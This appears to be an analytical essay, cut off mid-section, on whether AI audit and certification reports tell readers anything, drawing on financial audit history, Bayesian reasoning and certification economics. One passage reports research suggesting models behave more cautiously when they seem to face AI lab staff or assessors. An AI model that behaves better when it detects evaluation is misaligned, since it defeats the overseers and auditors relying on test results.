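# Do AI audit reports inform their readers or only signal compliance?

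## What an assurance report is and which AI reports now exist

An assurance report gives an independent party's written conclusion on whether a claim meets stated criteria, for readers who cannot check the claim themselves. A familiar example is the auditor's report in a company's annual accounts. Managers prepare the financial statements, an accounting firm examines them, and shareholders, who don't see the ledgers, read the firm's opinion. Accountants later extended the practice to environmental figures and cybersecurity. Companies that train large AI models now make similar claims, such as that a model poses little risk of catastrophe, and very few outsiders have the access or skill to test them.

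As of December 2026, six companies have just promised to hire the people who would write AI assurance reports, so whether readers would learn anything from these reports is now a practical question.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that companies that train and deploy the most capable models, known as frontier models, should set up four layers of controls and audits. The accord had no dates, but in December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX now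 appears in place of xAI, which signed the accord. Elon Musk heads both companies.

| Layer | Commitment of September 2026 | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
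| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and the assessors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of this is law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as the US government making self-regulation official, though a vague reference to future laws leaves room for stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start".

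The accord's short clause on outside assessors, as reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), says each company will partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies for this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor also wants rules, partly to protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Both critics have a commercial interest, since Desai runs Schellman, a firm that offers AI assurance, and stricter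 entry rules would probably suit established firms. Their complaint still seems right to me, because a journalist with no such stake, Krywko, also found no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves in a September 2026 survey, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

The accord also has no rule on what an assessor must write down. It provides for no readers except the members of the board committee, so a company could keep all four promises without showing the public any of the assessment.

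### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants already have a general template for this work, ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that AI assessors should adopt it instead of inventing their own. (Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits.) To illustrate the standard, suppose a developer claims that its safeguards against the use of a model for biological weapons worked throughout 2026.

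The developer makes the claim. The assessor must be independent of the developer, competent and professionally sceptical. The readers, whom the standard calls intended users, might be the developer's board, a regulator, a customer or the public. ISAE 3000 also gives a separate role to whoever commissions the engagement, because that could be a regulator or a large customer. Under the accord, the developer hires its own assessor.

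The subject matter is what is being examined, in this case the safeguards. In another engagement it might be a hiring algorithm's decisions or how a company carries out its risk assessments.

The criteria are the standard against which the assessor judges the claim. ISAE 3000 requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, which rules out many of the claims AI companies make. An assessor can audit the claim that a system selects people from different demographic groups at rates within a set tolerance but, as Brown points out, not the claim that "the system is fair". Financial auditors take their criteria from established accounting standards, while most AI assessors still have to use criteria written for a single engagement and decide for themselves whether those criteria are suitable.

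The accord looks weakest in its criterion that controls operate "as intended", because the developer decides what is intended. A weak control that works as designed would meet it. The timetable adds to the problem, since the companies must hire their assessors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls. The White House's December statement, as carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the job differently, as hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Showing that a model is safe requires different criteria and evidence from showing that its controls work as designed.

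Evidence is whatever the assessor gathers to compare the subject matter with the criteria, such as documents, interviews and test results. In what the standard calls an attestation engagement, another party, often the developer, does the measuring and the assessor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the assessor does the measuring too. An AI model is harder to assess than a ledger because it can respond differently to the same prompt each time, and Brown acknowledges that nobody has settled how many runs make a sufficient sample. A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied the identity they presented to a model but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give apparent AI lab employees more cautious answers, after longer and more critical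 reasoning. If a model recognises that it is dealing with an assessor, it may therefore behave somewhat better than it does with ordinary users.

Last comes the conclusion, and here the standard allows two levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the assessor states it positively. For the developer in the example, the sentence might run:

> In our opinion, the safeguards operated effectively, in all material respects, throughout 2026.

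Limited assurance is a lower level, and the assessor states it as an absence:

> Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the safeguards did not operate effectively in 2026.

A hurried reader can easily miss the difference between the two sentences. The second is only as reliable as the search behind it, because someone who checks very little will notice few problems. Readers therefore need a description of the work to judge what a limited conclusion is worth. The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as the benchmark for its method for auditing very large online platforms, and it required reasonable assurance. The accord's signatories did not commit to either level of assurance.

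### How the financial audit report became a standard verdict

For most of the twentieth century, financial audit reports used largely standard wording. Britain's Companies Act of 1900 required an annual audit of every registered company. From 1934 the New York Stock Exchange required listed companies to provide an annual audit report, with standard paragraphs on the scope of the audit and the auditor's opinion. Auditors could give a clean verdict (an unqualified opinion), state an exception (a qualified opinion), reject the financial statements (an adverse opinion) or decline to give a view (a disclaimer). Most companies on the big stock markets got the clean verdict, so investors read much the same words about nearly all of them.

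*The art of conversation*, a lecture on the reform of audit reports, compares this with a compulsory emissions test for cars. The owner learns that the car passed, but not how it did against other cars. The rationale for the old format was the traditional view that an auditor's job is only to give an opinion on whether the managers' statements present the company's condition fairly under the accounting rules, not to supply information about the company.

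The 2008 financial crisis, following earlier corporate scandals, made that view hard to defend. Tony Cates, then head of UK audit at the accounting firm KPMG, later said that the profession had complied with the standards in almost all cases but had still lost public trust. He described the old report as "a binary yes/no opinion" in "heavily standardised, generic text". Cates was launching a longer report that KPMG was offering to its clients, so he had a reason to criticise the short one. By then, regulators also thought that a report should do more than state a pass, and experienced readers of accounts wanted more information than it gave them.

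Britain's Financial Reporting Council moved first, telling auditors in June 2013 to describe the risks of misstatement that had most affected their work, disclose the size of error they treated as material, and explain the scope of the audit. The international standard-setter followed in January 2015, and nearly 70 other jurisdictions adopted similar rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted its version in June 2017, which took effect for the largest companies in mid-2019 and for the rest at the end of 2020. The new items are called critical audit matters in the United States and key audit matters elsewhere.

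*The art of conversation* counts 31 responses to the British consultation of February 2013. Of these, 52% already raised boilerplate wording as a concern and 58% expected the change to help readers judge the quality of audits, so some respondents held both views. The American proposal of 2016 drew 88 letters, half of them opposed and about a third in favour.

### Boilerplate, and three questions about any report

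Boilerplate is wording that would be the same for almost any client. A quick test for it is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether any sentence becomes false. A report is informative if it should change a reasonable reader's estimate of the risk.

How informative a report is depends only partly on whether its wording is standard or specific to the company. An adverse opinion uses standard phrases but is highly informative because auditors so rarely give one. A paragraph full of details about one company can still teach an attentive reader nothing if the company had already published them elsewhere in its annual report.

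With any assurance report, it helps to ask separately whether the assessor did good work, whether the conclusion is right, and whether the report tells the reader anything. A careless assessor can be right by luck. An assessor can also do good work and reach the right conclusion, but write it up in two sentences that tell readers nothing new.

The collapse of Carillion, a large British contractor, shows why the distinction matters. KPMG's report on the 2016 accounts listed three key audit matters: revenue from contracts, revenue from a licensing agreement, and the value of goodwill, the premium Carillion had paid for businesses it acquired. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed a year later. Critics allege that KPMG failed to challenge highly questionable assumptions by management about construction revenue and goodwill, even though its report had named both areas.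 That complaint is about the audit work. *The art of conversation* criticises the report's text, because the wording seemed unlikely to make investors look harder at the company's estimates.

Readers are badly placed to answer the first question themselves because an audit is what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot easily judge even after the purchase. The second question is also hard for catastrophic AI risk, since a safe model would be expected to go a year without disaster, but so would a moderately dangerous one most of the time. The text of the report is the part that an outsider can examine.

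### The documents now called AI audits

People use "AI audit" for at least four kinds of document:

- **Legally required audits:** a law obliges a company to hire an auditor, as New York City and the European Union already do for some systems.
- **Certificates:** a certifying body confirms that an organisation meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how it manages AI and leaves out how its models perform.
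- **Reviews of a developer's risk report:** an assessor judges the developer's own published argument about how dangerous its models are, as the nonprofit METR has done for Anthropic.
- **Embedded assessments:** assessors work inside the developer, with access close to that of its own staff, and report on what they find.

Nothing in the accord settles which of these the six companies must buy. A certificate might do.

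Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It covers developers with revenue above $500 million a year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from 1 January 2028 each such developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

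The act also requires the auditor to state in the report whether the developer has substantially complied and, if not, to explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that does not get the audit done risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

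"Substantially complied" is still a pass-or-fail verdict on compliance with the act, not an estimate of how dangerous a model is. To comply, the developer must, among other things, follow a safety framework that it writes itself, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as a possible catastrophic risk. In that respect, the criteria are as much the developer's own as they are under the accord. But the developer has to publish the framework, so a reader in Illinois will at least be able to see how demanding the criteria were.

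## How much a pass-or-fail opinion or certificate can tell a reader

The auditor in Illinois will have to conclude either that the developer has substantially complied with the act or that it hasn't. How much a reader learns from such a verdict depends on how often good systems pass and how often bad ones do. If almost every system passes, good or bad, a pass is weak evidence, even when the assessor has spent months on the work.

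### From a verdict to an estimate

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. For a clean report it reads:

> P(defect | clean) = P(clean | defect) × P(defect) ÷ P(clean)

The term on the left, P(defect | clean), is the probability that a system has a serious defect once the reader has seen a clean report. On the right, P(clean | defect) is the share of defective systems that get a clean report, P(defect) is the reader's estimate of the probability of a serious defect before seeing the report, and P(clean) is the share of all systems that get a clean report.

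Take an invented market in which 10% of AI systems have a serious defect. Assessors give a clean report to 99.5% of the sound systems and to 85% of the defective ones. Out of 2,000 systems, 1,800 are sound and 200 defective, and the reports come out like this:

| Report | Sound systems | Defective systems | Chance of a defect, given this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,791 | 170 | 8.7% |
| Adverse | 9 | 30 | 76.9% |

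A clean report barely changes a reader's estimate, lowering it from 10% to 8.7% (170 ÷ 1,961). An adverse report raises it to about 77%, but fewer than 2% of systems get one.

Suppose the reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the system has a defect. An adverse report is 30 times as likely for a defective system as for a sound one (15% against 0.5%), so it raises the odds to 30 to 9. A clean report is 0.85 times as likely for a defective system as for a sound one (85% against 99.5%), so it lowers the odds only slightly, to 0.85 to 9.

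A clean report is weak evidence in this example because assessors pass 85% of defective systems. The 99.5% pass rate for sound systems isn't the problem, since sound systems ought to pass. If assessors passed only 40% of defective systems and nothing else changed, a clean report would lower the reader's estimate of the chance of a defect from 10% to 4.3%. Readers almost never know how often an assessor passes defective systems, and most assessors don't know their own rate. A description of the tests is usually the best substitute, since a reader can at least ask what kinds of defect those tests would have missed.

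### Counting the information

Information theory has a way to average over all the verdicts an assessor might give. It starts with entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. For a yes-or-no question with probability p:

> H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If a system has a 10% chance of having a defect, the entropy is 0.469 bits, which is the most a reader can learn on average about whether the defect exists. The mutual information between the report and the defect is the entropy before the report minus the average entropy after it, with each possible verdict weighted by how often it occurs. It ranges from zero, when the verdict is unrelated to the defect, to the full 0.469 bits, when the verdict always settles whether there is one.

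In the invented market, the reader's entropy is 0.425 bits after a clean report and 0.779 after an adverse one. The weighted average is 0.9805 × 0.425 + 0.0195 × 0.779, or 0.432. The report therefore carries 0.469 − 0.432 = 0.037 bits, about 8% of what was at stake. (Oddly, an adverse report leaves the reader with more entropy than before, since 77% is closer to a coin toss than 10% is. The average still comes down.)

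Suppose another assessor sorts the same 2,000 systems into three grades. Of the sound systems, 70% get no findings, 28% minor findings and 2% serious findings. Of the defective systems, 20% get no findings, 30% minor findings and 50% serious findings.

| Report | Sound systems | Defective systems | Chance of a defect, given this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,260 | 40 | 3.1% |
| Minor findings | 504 | 60 | 10.6% |
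| Serious findings | 36 | 100 | 73.5% |

This report carries 0.146 bits of information, about four times as much. "No findings" is now useful good news for a reader, and "minor findings" leaves the reader's estimate roughly unchanged.

Most of the improvement comes from catching more defects and being willing to report them, rather than from the extra grade. The three-grade assessor raises serious findings about half of the defective systems, while the pass-or-fail assessor fails only 15% of them. If the three-grade assessor did the same work but published only "pass" or "fail", the report would carry 0.131 bits if minor findings counted as a pass and 0.069 if they counted as a fail. The number of grades matters more when the line between pass and fail is in the wrong place, because a two-way verdict then loses over half of the information in the assessor's findings.

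Measuring a report's information in bits also doesn't account for the decision the reader has to make. A buyer who rejects any system with more than a 20% chance of a serious defect would reject 30 of the 200 defective systems using the pass-or-fail reports and 100 using the three-grade reports. With the three-grade reports, the buyer would also reject 36 sound systems instead of 9. Whether catching more defective systems justifies rejecting more sound ones depends on how much harm a defect would do, and for a dangerous enough defect it clearly does.

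### Uniform, redundant and withheld

A report can carry very little for different reasons, and the cures differ too.

A pass-or-fail opinion or certificate may use the same text for every client. If the wording doesn't vary with the state of the system, it gives the reader no information about that state. The assessor can fix this by writing about the particular client.

A redundant report varies from client to client, but its readers already knew what is in it, perhaps from the developer's own risk report. They learn only that the assessor agrees, which is slightly useful. Any calculation of how much a report tells a reader should start from what that reader already knows, so a report that is redundant for a specialist can still inform a member of the public.

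An assessor may have the evidence but withhold it from the report. A reader can't recover the test scores from a "pass", however it is worded. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which issues pass-or-fail labels to firms and typically treats the exact test results as confidential.

Measures of text similarity can identify uniform reports, but not redundant reports or withheld evidence. A redundant report may score as highly original, and readers can't tell from the text that evidence was withheld unless the assessor mentions that something is missing.

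### What standard wording is good for

Uniform passages can be useful. A template puts each fact in a fixed place, so a reader who knows the template can compare two companies quickly.

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports are a good example. In each one, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Three organizations in different fields have put theirs online. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which the nonprofit tests AI models. OneTrust's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers compliance software, and QuesTek Innovations' report (2025) covers its materials-design service. All three open with nearly the same long sentence about what the accounting firm examined and under which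 criteria.

Because the sentences match, readers can see differences that many would miss if each firm described its scope in its own style. METR's assessor looked at the design of the controls on a single date, 1 August 2025. OneTrust's also looked at whether the controls worked, from October 2024 to September 2025. QuesTek's did the same, but only from late November 2023 to late February 2024. Deloitte's *Providing Assurance through SOC Reports* gives six to twelve months as the period for such tests, so QuesTek's three months is short, and a buyer might want to ask why.

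Standard wording also makes any departure from it easy to notice. In the invented market, an adverse report multiplies the odds of a defect by 30 because sound systems so rarely get one. If assessors wrote freely, a negative remark might reflect a problem with the system or just the assessor's pessimism, whereas "except for the following" in a standard report means the assessor found a problem.

But the argument holds only if assessors depart from the standard form when they should. A reader who sees a thousand clean reports can't tell from them whether all the systems were sound or the assessors were timid.

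### Why a certifier can profit from saying little

Economists have long studied whether good companies will demand more detailed reports to set themselves apart, with work going back to the 1970s, as Asseyer and Weksler note in *Certification Design with Common Values*. The classic argument that they will assumes that sellers can prove their quality themselves, at little cost. If they can, information unravels. The best seller proves its quality, buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent, the next-best seller finds it worthwhile to speak up, and so on until only the worst is silent.

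Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, asked what happens when the proof has to come from a certifier who charges for it and decides how much to reveal. In outline, the model runs like this:

1. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose.
2. Each seller, knowing its own quality, decides whether to pay.
3. The certifier learns the quality of each seller that pays and publishes whatever its rule prescribes.
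4. Buyers compete for the product and pay what they expect it to be worth.

Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, sellers of low-value products won't seek certification, because it would reveal the low value. The certifier's most profitable fee is $25. Sellers in the better half of the market pay it, and those in the worse half sell uncertified at their average value of $25. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the whole market.

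Now suppose the certifier gives a certificate to any seller who pays and publishes only the fact that the seller has one. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate is the worst and offer it nothing. They pay $50, the average value, for any certified product. Every seller is therefore willing to pay a fee of just under $50, even the excellent ones, because they would get nothing without a certificate. The certifier earns about four times as much as it would by fully disclosing quality, but its certificate carries zero bits of information about quality because every seller has one.

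Some products may be worse than useless to buyers, for example because they are dangerous. Excluding them raises what buyers will pay for the rest, so the certifier sets a minimum standard. Lizzeri showed that, in a class of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Strong demand for certificates is therefore poor evidence that they inform anybody, since sellers may be paying to avoid the suspicion that falls on companies without one.

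The result depends on there being only one certifier, which everybody trusts to follow its announced rule. It also requires that quality is fixed before the certifier arrives, that sellers know the quality and buyers don't, and that buyers treat a missing certificate as very bad news. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that bribery alone wouldn't overturn the result, because a certifier that reveals nothing has nothing to offer a seller in return for a bribe.

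Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Intuitively, a rival can offer the best sellers a report that sets them apart, and once they leave, the vague certificate is worth less to those who remain. The certifier's best policy also changes if sellers can choose the quality of their products, because a seller has no reason to spend money on quality that nobody will see. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) studied this case in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*. They found that the certifier's presence improves quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed, and that the certifier's best policy can range from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure.

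The model fits AI certificates only partly. Its assumption about missing certificates fits SOC 2 rather well. Corporate Compliance Insights describes procurement teams at large companies demanding a SOC 2 report, sales teams racing to get one, and everybody moving on once the vendor hands it over. The assessed company also usually pays, as in the model. The assumption of fixed quality fits badly, because developers can spend more on safeguards, and a revealing report would give them a reason to.

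Competition is harder to judge. Many firms issue SOC 2 reports, so the market doesn't look like a monopoly, but they all use the AICPA's format. Bodies that certify companies against an ISO standard also share a format. A company that wants to stand out can't get much more disclosure by switching firms, so the firms have more room to compete on price, speed and reputation. The kind of competition that leads to full revelation in Lizzeri's model would have to happen between schemes rather than between firms in the same scheme.

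A more charitable explanation for coarse labels is that a voluntary scheme has to attract applicants. A middling company might apply for a pass mark but avoid a scheme that would publish its score of 61 out of 100, leaving the public with no information about it. American energy labels fit this pattern. As *Coarse Grades* describes, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives the exact energy use and expected cost. The White House Accord is voluntary, so demanding detailed grades might drive signatories away. This explanation doesn't apply in Illinois, where developers covered by the state's law can't decline the audit.

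### What outsiders see of SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

AI companies mostly buy three products of this kind, and the public sees less of each than a customer does.

| Document | What the assessor examines | What a customer can usually get | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Design of controls on one date | The full report, on request | A statement that the company has one |
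| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Design and operation of controls over several months | The full report, with each test and its result | A statement that the company has one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | The certificate, and more if the company agrees | The certificate and its scope |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls on an AI agent, and its behaviour in tests | The audit report, if the company shares it | The certificate and the company's announcements |

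In METR's SOC 2 report, which is public, the firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls "were suitably designed" to meet METR's security commitments. The conclusion holds only if the controls also operated effectively and if Amazon, which hosts the platform, maintained its own controls. Insight Assurance tested neither condition. The examination also excluded METR's developer sandboxes and covered only security, one of the five categories a SOC 2 report can include (the others are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy).

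With a different name, platform, host and dates, the opinion would fit almost any other company. The specific material comes later, in METR's own description of its system. A developer considering giving METR early access to a model would find it useful to learn there that METR treats even the existence of an unreleased model as sensitive, and that it has used code names, information silos within teams and short data retention to protect such secrets. Readers would not learn whether METR is good at judging the dangers of AI, because that is outside the report's subject matter.

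In a Type 2 report, the assessor also lists the tests and their results. Suppose the rule is that staff who leave lose their access within a day. The assessor might check 25 departures and find two people whose accounts stayed open for a week, which the report would list as an exception. The assessor can still give an unqualified opinion if the exceptions aren't serious enough to matter overall. A Type 2 report therefore gives readers something like the three-grade report in the example, but only if they read the test results as well as the pass-or-fail opinion.

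Most people never get the choice. Insight Assurance's opinion ends with a standard paragraph that restricts the report to METR's managers, its customers and business partners, prospective ones, their advisers and sufficiently knowledgeable regulators, and adds that anyone else "should not" use it. METR published it regardless. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to AI models, did something more usual. According to TechInformed, its website described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 "certified" and offered the reports on request with its enterprise plan. (An assessor gives an opinion in a SOC 2 report and doesn't certify anything, but companies often use the word.)

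For an AI developer, the scope may matter more than the opinion. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance tells assessors to obtain a developer's SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports and confirm that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. The need for this check implies that such reports don't always cover them. A developer could show customers a clean SOC 2 report even if nobody independent had examined how it protects its models. Desai likewise warns that if major risks fall outside the scope of an assessment under the accord, customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement. The AICPA is revising its criteria, and KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

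**ISO/IEC 42001.** The certificate names the organisation and the activities it covers, but the certifying body's detailed findings normally stay with the company.

Certifying bodies don't issue certificates of failure, so the public loses the more informative of the two results. In the invented market, a system with an adverse report had a 77% chance of being defective. Suppose now that the 39 systems that fail simply get no certificate, and that the market contains another 2,000 systems, equally good on average, whose makers never applied. An outsider can't tell these two groups apart. Of the 2,039 systems without a certificate, 230 are defective, so the chance of a defect is 11.3%, compared with 8.7% for a system with a certificate. Knowing whether a system has a certificate therefore provides only about 0.001 bits of information about whether it is defective.

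The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. It deals more directly with how a system behaves. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for help with certification, the standard has 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Assessors review the operational controls every year and repeat the technical tests at least every quarter.

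Sensiba, an audit firm, tests AI agents for false statements, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The company whose agent is tested can fix the weaknesses before Sensiba writes the final report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company with a certified agent, also puts the repairs before the final report.

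Fixing problems before certification makes the agents better, but an agent that failed a third of its first-round tests can still get the same certificate as one that passed them all. The first-round results might well help predict how each agent will handle an attack that nobody has tested yet. A reader would find them only in the audit report, and only if the assessor included them.

The public often gets a count of tests instead. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain the certificate, for an internal platform called aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests. That many tests take a lot of effort, so the number is a little reassuring. But a reader would want to know how many tests the platform failed at first, how badly, and what KPMG changed before revising an estimate of risk by much. The certificate also does not cover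 the rest of the firm's AI.

The quarterly retests are the most promising part of the scheme, because developers update agents often and an annual verdict can be out of date within weeks. How much the retests add depends on what each round covers. In the invented market, four clean reports in a row would lower the chance of a defect to 5.6% if each round had an independent chance of catching it. If every round used the same tests and missed the same defects, the chance would stay at about 8.7% however often the assessor repeated them.

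A failed retest would provide rare, valuable information that ordinary certificates lack, if outsiders could see it. The Cloud Security Alliance is adding AIUC-1 certificates to its public STAR Registry, which should make it easier to check who holds one. But a certificate may disappear from a list because the agent failed, the company stopped paying or the company withdrew the product. A customer can ask for the latest retest results and ask exactly which version of the agent the assessor tested. The AICPA and AIUC now offer SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification together, according to Desai. If assessors listed failed agent tests the way they already list exceptions in a Type 2 report, at least customers would see more than a pass.

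## What critical audit matters say and how similar their wording is

Financial regulators have already tried to make auditors report more than a pass. Since 2019, an American auditor who gives a company an unqualified opinion must usually also describe the hardest parts of the audit, called critical audit matters (CAMs). The descriptions do not change the opinion, so anything a reader gains from CAMs has to come from what the descriptions say.

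### How an auditor chooses and describes a CAM

The rule is the PCAOB's *AS 3101*. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies.) An auditor applies it in five steps:

1. List every matter that the auditor told the audit committee about, or had to. The audit committee is the group of directors who oversee the audit.
2. Keep the matters that relate to material accounts or disclosures, meaning those important enough to affect a reader's view of the financial statements.
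3. From these, pick out any that involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment".
4. Describe each one in the report or, if there are none, state that.
5. Record in the audit files why each matter that passed the second step did or did not become a CAM.

The third step leaves the most room for judgment. The auditor weighs six factors: the risk of a material misstatement, the judgment it takes to audit management's estimates, significant unusual transactions, how subjective the audit tests were, how much effort and specialist help they took, and the nature of the evidence. None of the factors has a numerical threshold, so two careful auditors could disagree.

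The PCAOB expects most audits to produce at least one CAM, so a reader learns very little from the mere presence of one.

For each CAM, the auditor must identify the matter, explain the main reasons for choosing it, describe how the audit addressed it, and refer to the relevant accounts or disclosures. The description of how the audit addressed the matter may cover one or more of the general approach, the procedures, their outcome and key observations, so an auditor can comply by listing tests without giving results.

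Two notes in the standard narrow the content further. The auditor must not imply a separate opinion on the matter. The PCAOB also doesn't expect auditors to reveal facts that the company hasn't published, unless they need those facts to explain the CAM. That leaves the company in charge of its own disclosures, but a compliant CAM may therefore contain no new facts about the company.

Some of the text is boilerplate because the PCAOB supplies a fixed paragraph to introduce the CAMs and another for reports that have none. The CAM requirements don't apply to audits of brokers and dealers, most investment companies, employee stock plans and "emerging growth companies", a legal category that includes many newly listed businesses.

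### How KAMs and the first British rule differ

Most other countries with such a rule use key audit matters (KAMs), which come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *International Standard on Auditing 701* (ISA 701). Under ISA 701, the auditor starts with the matters discussed with the company's directors, narrows them to those that required significant attention, and then chooses those "of most significance in the audit".

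The KAM test ranks matters relative to others in the same audit, so the hardest part of even an easy audit can qualify. The CAM test is in principle absolute, so an easy audit could have no CAMs. In practice, the PCAOB expects at least one CAM, which brings the two tests closer together, and it predicted that auditors would often report the same matters under either.

Britain's 2013 rule focused on the risks of misstatement in the accounts rather than the auditor's difficulties. *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), a review by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), confirmed that auditors would still have to disclose their materiality threshold, the size of error they treat as material, after Britain moved to key audit matters (KAMs) that year.

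| | US CAM | International KAM | British risk, 2013 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A material matter that was especially challenging, subjective or complex to audit | A matter of most significance in the audit | A risk of misstatement that most affected the audit's strategy, resources and direction |
| What the auditor must explain | Why it is a CAM and how the audit addressed it | Why it is a KAM and how the audit addressed it | The risk, and how the scope of the audit responded to it |
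| Results of the audit work | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Materiality threshold | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |

The IAASB's *The New Auditor's Report* (2017) describes some smaller differences between the American and international standards. A significant weakness in a company's internal controls can't be a CAM by itself, because companies don't have to disclose it, so it doesn't relate to a material account or disclosure. An auditor can mention it only as a reason for choosing another matter as a CAM. ISA 701 lets an auditor withhold a KAM in "extremely rare circumstances", if the harm from publishing it would outweigh the public benefit, but AS 3101 has no such exception. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion must still report KAMs but may not report CAMs.

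### The American rule in 2026

The definition of a CAM is the same as in 2017, and the PCAOB has not proposed changing it. Its November 2026 agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists no CAM amendment among its recent standards, proposals or active projects.

Ho (2026), in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, reports that the PCAOB asked in June for comments on a possible project to revise AS 3101. The project would examine why the average number of CAMs keeps falling, whether their content could be more useful, and whether the definition of a CAM excludes some difficult areas of an audit.

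The PCAOB (2026) received 35 letters in response to its request for comment. The audit profession's Center for Audit Quality, or CAQ (2026), recommended against a new project on CAMs. A committee of finance executives wanted the board to evaluate whether CAMs help readers make decisions at all (FEI Daily, *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment*). Auditors write CAMs and companies pay for the audits, so neither group is a neutral judge. The PCAOB's staff found that opinions differed and plan to review again how CAMs have worked before deciding whether to do anything else.

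According to Deloitte's *PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group Requests Nominations Related to Critical Audit Matters* (2026), the group asked the public to nominate the most useful CAMs and KAMs in annual filings for 2025 and intends to publish its three favourites. These may serve as examples of good practice.

The international standard is also changing slightly. The IAASB (2025) included ISA 701 in a set of narrow amendments. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, has issued a revised national version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 701* (2026), for accounting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026.

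### One disclosure, phrase by phrase

The FRC's 2016 review reprints part of the audit report on the 2014 accounts of EVRAZ, a steel company run mainly from Russia. EVRAZ was listed in London, so the auditor, EY, described a risk under the British rule rather than a CAM, but the format is much the same. The report is better than most, since it won an award from the Investment Association, which represents British fund managers.

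One entry concerns the possible impairment of goodwill and other assets, meaning that the company might have to reduce their value in its accounts. Some phrases could only be about EVRAZ, and others would fit almost anyone:

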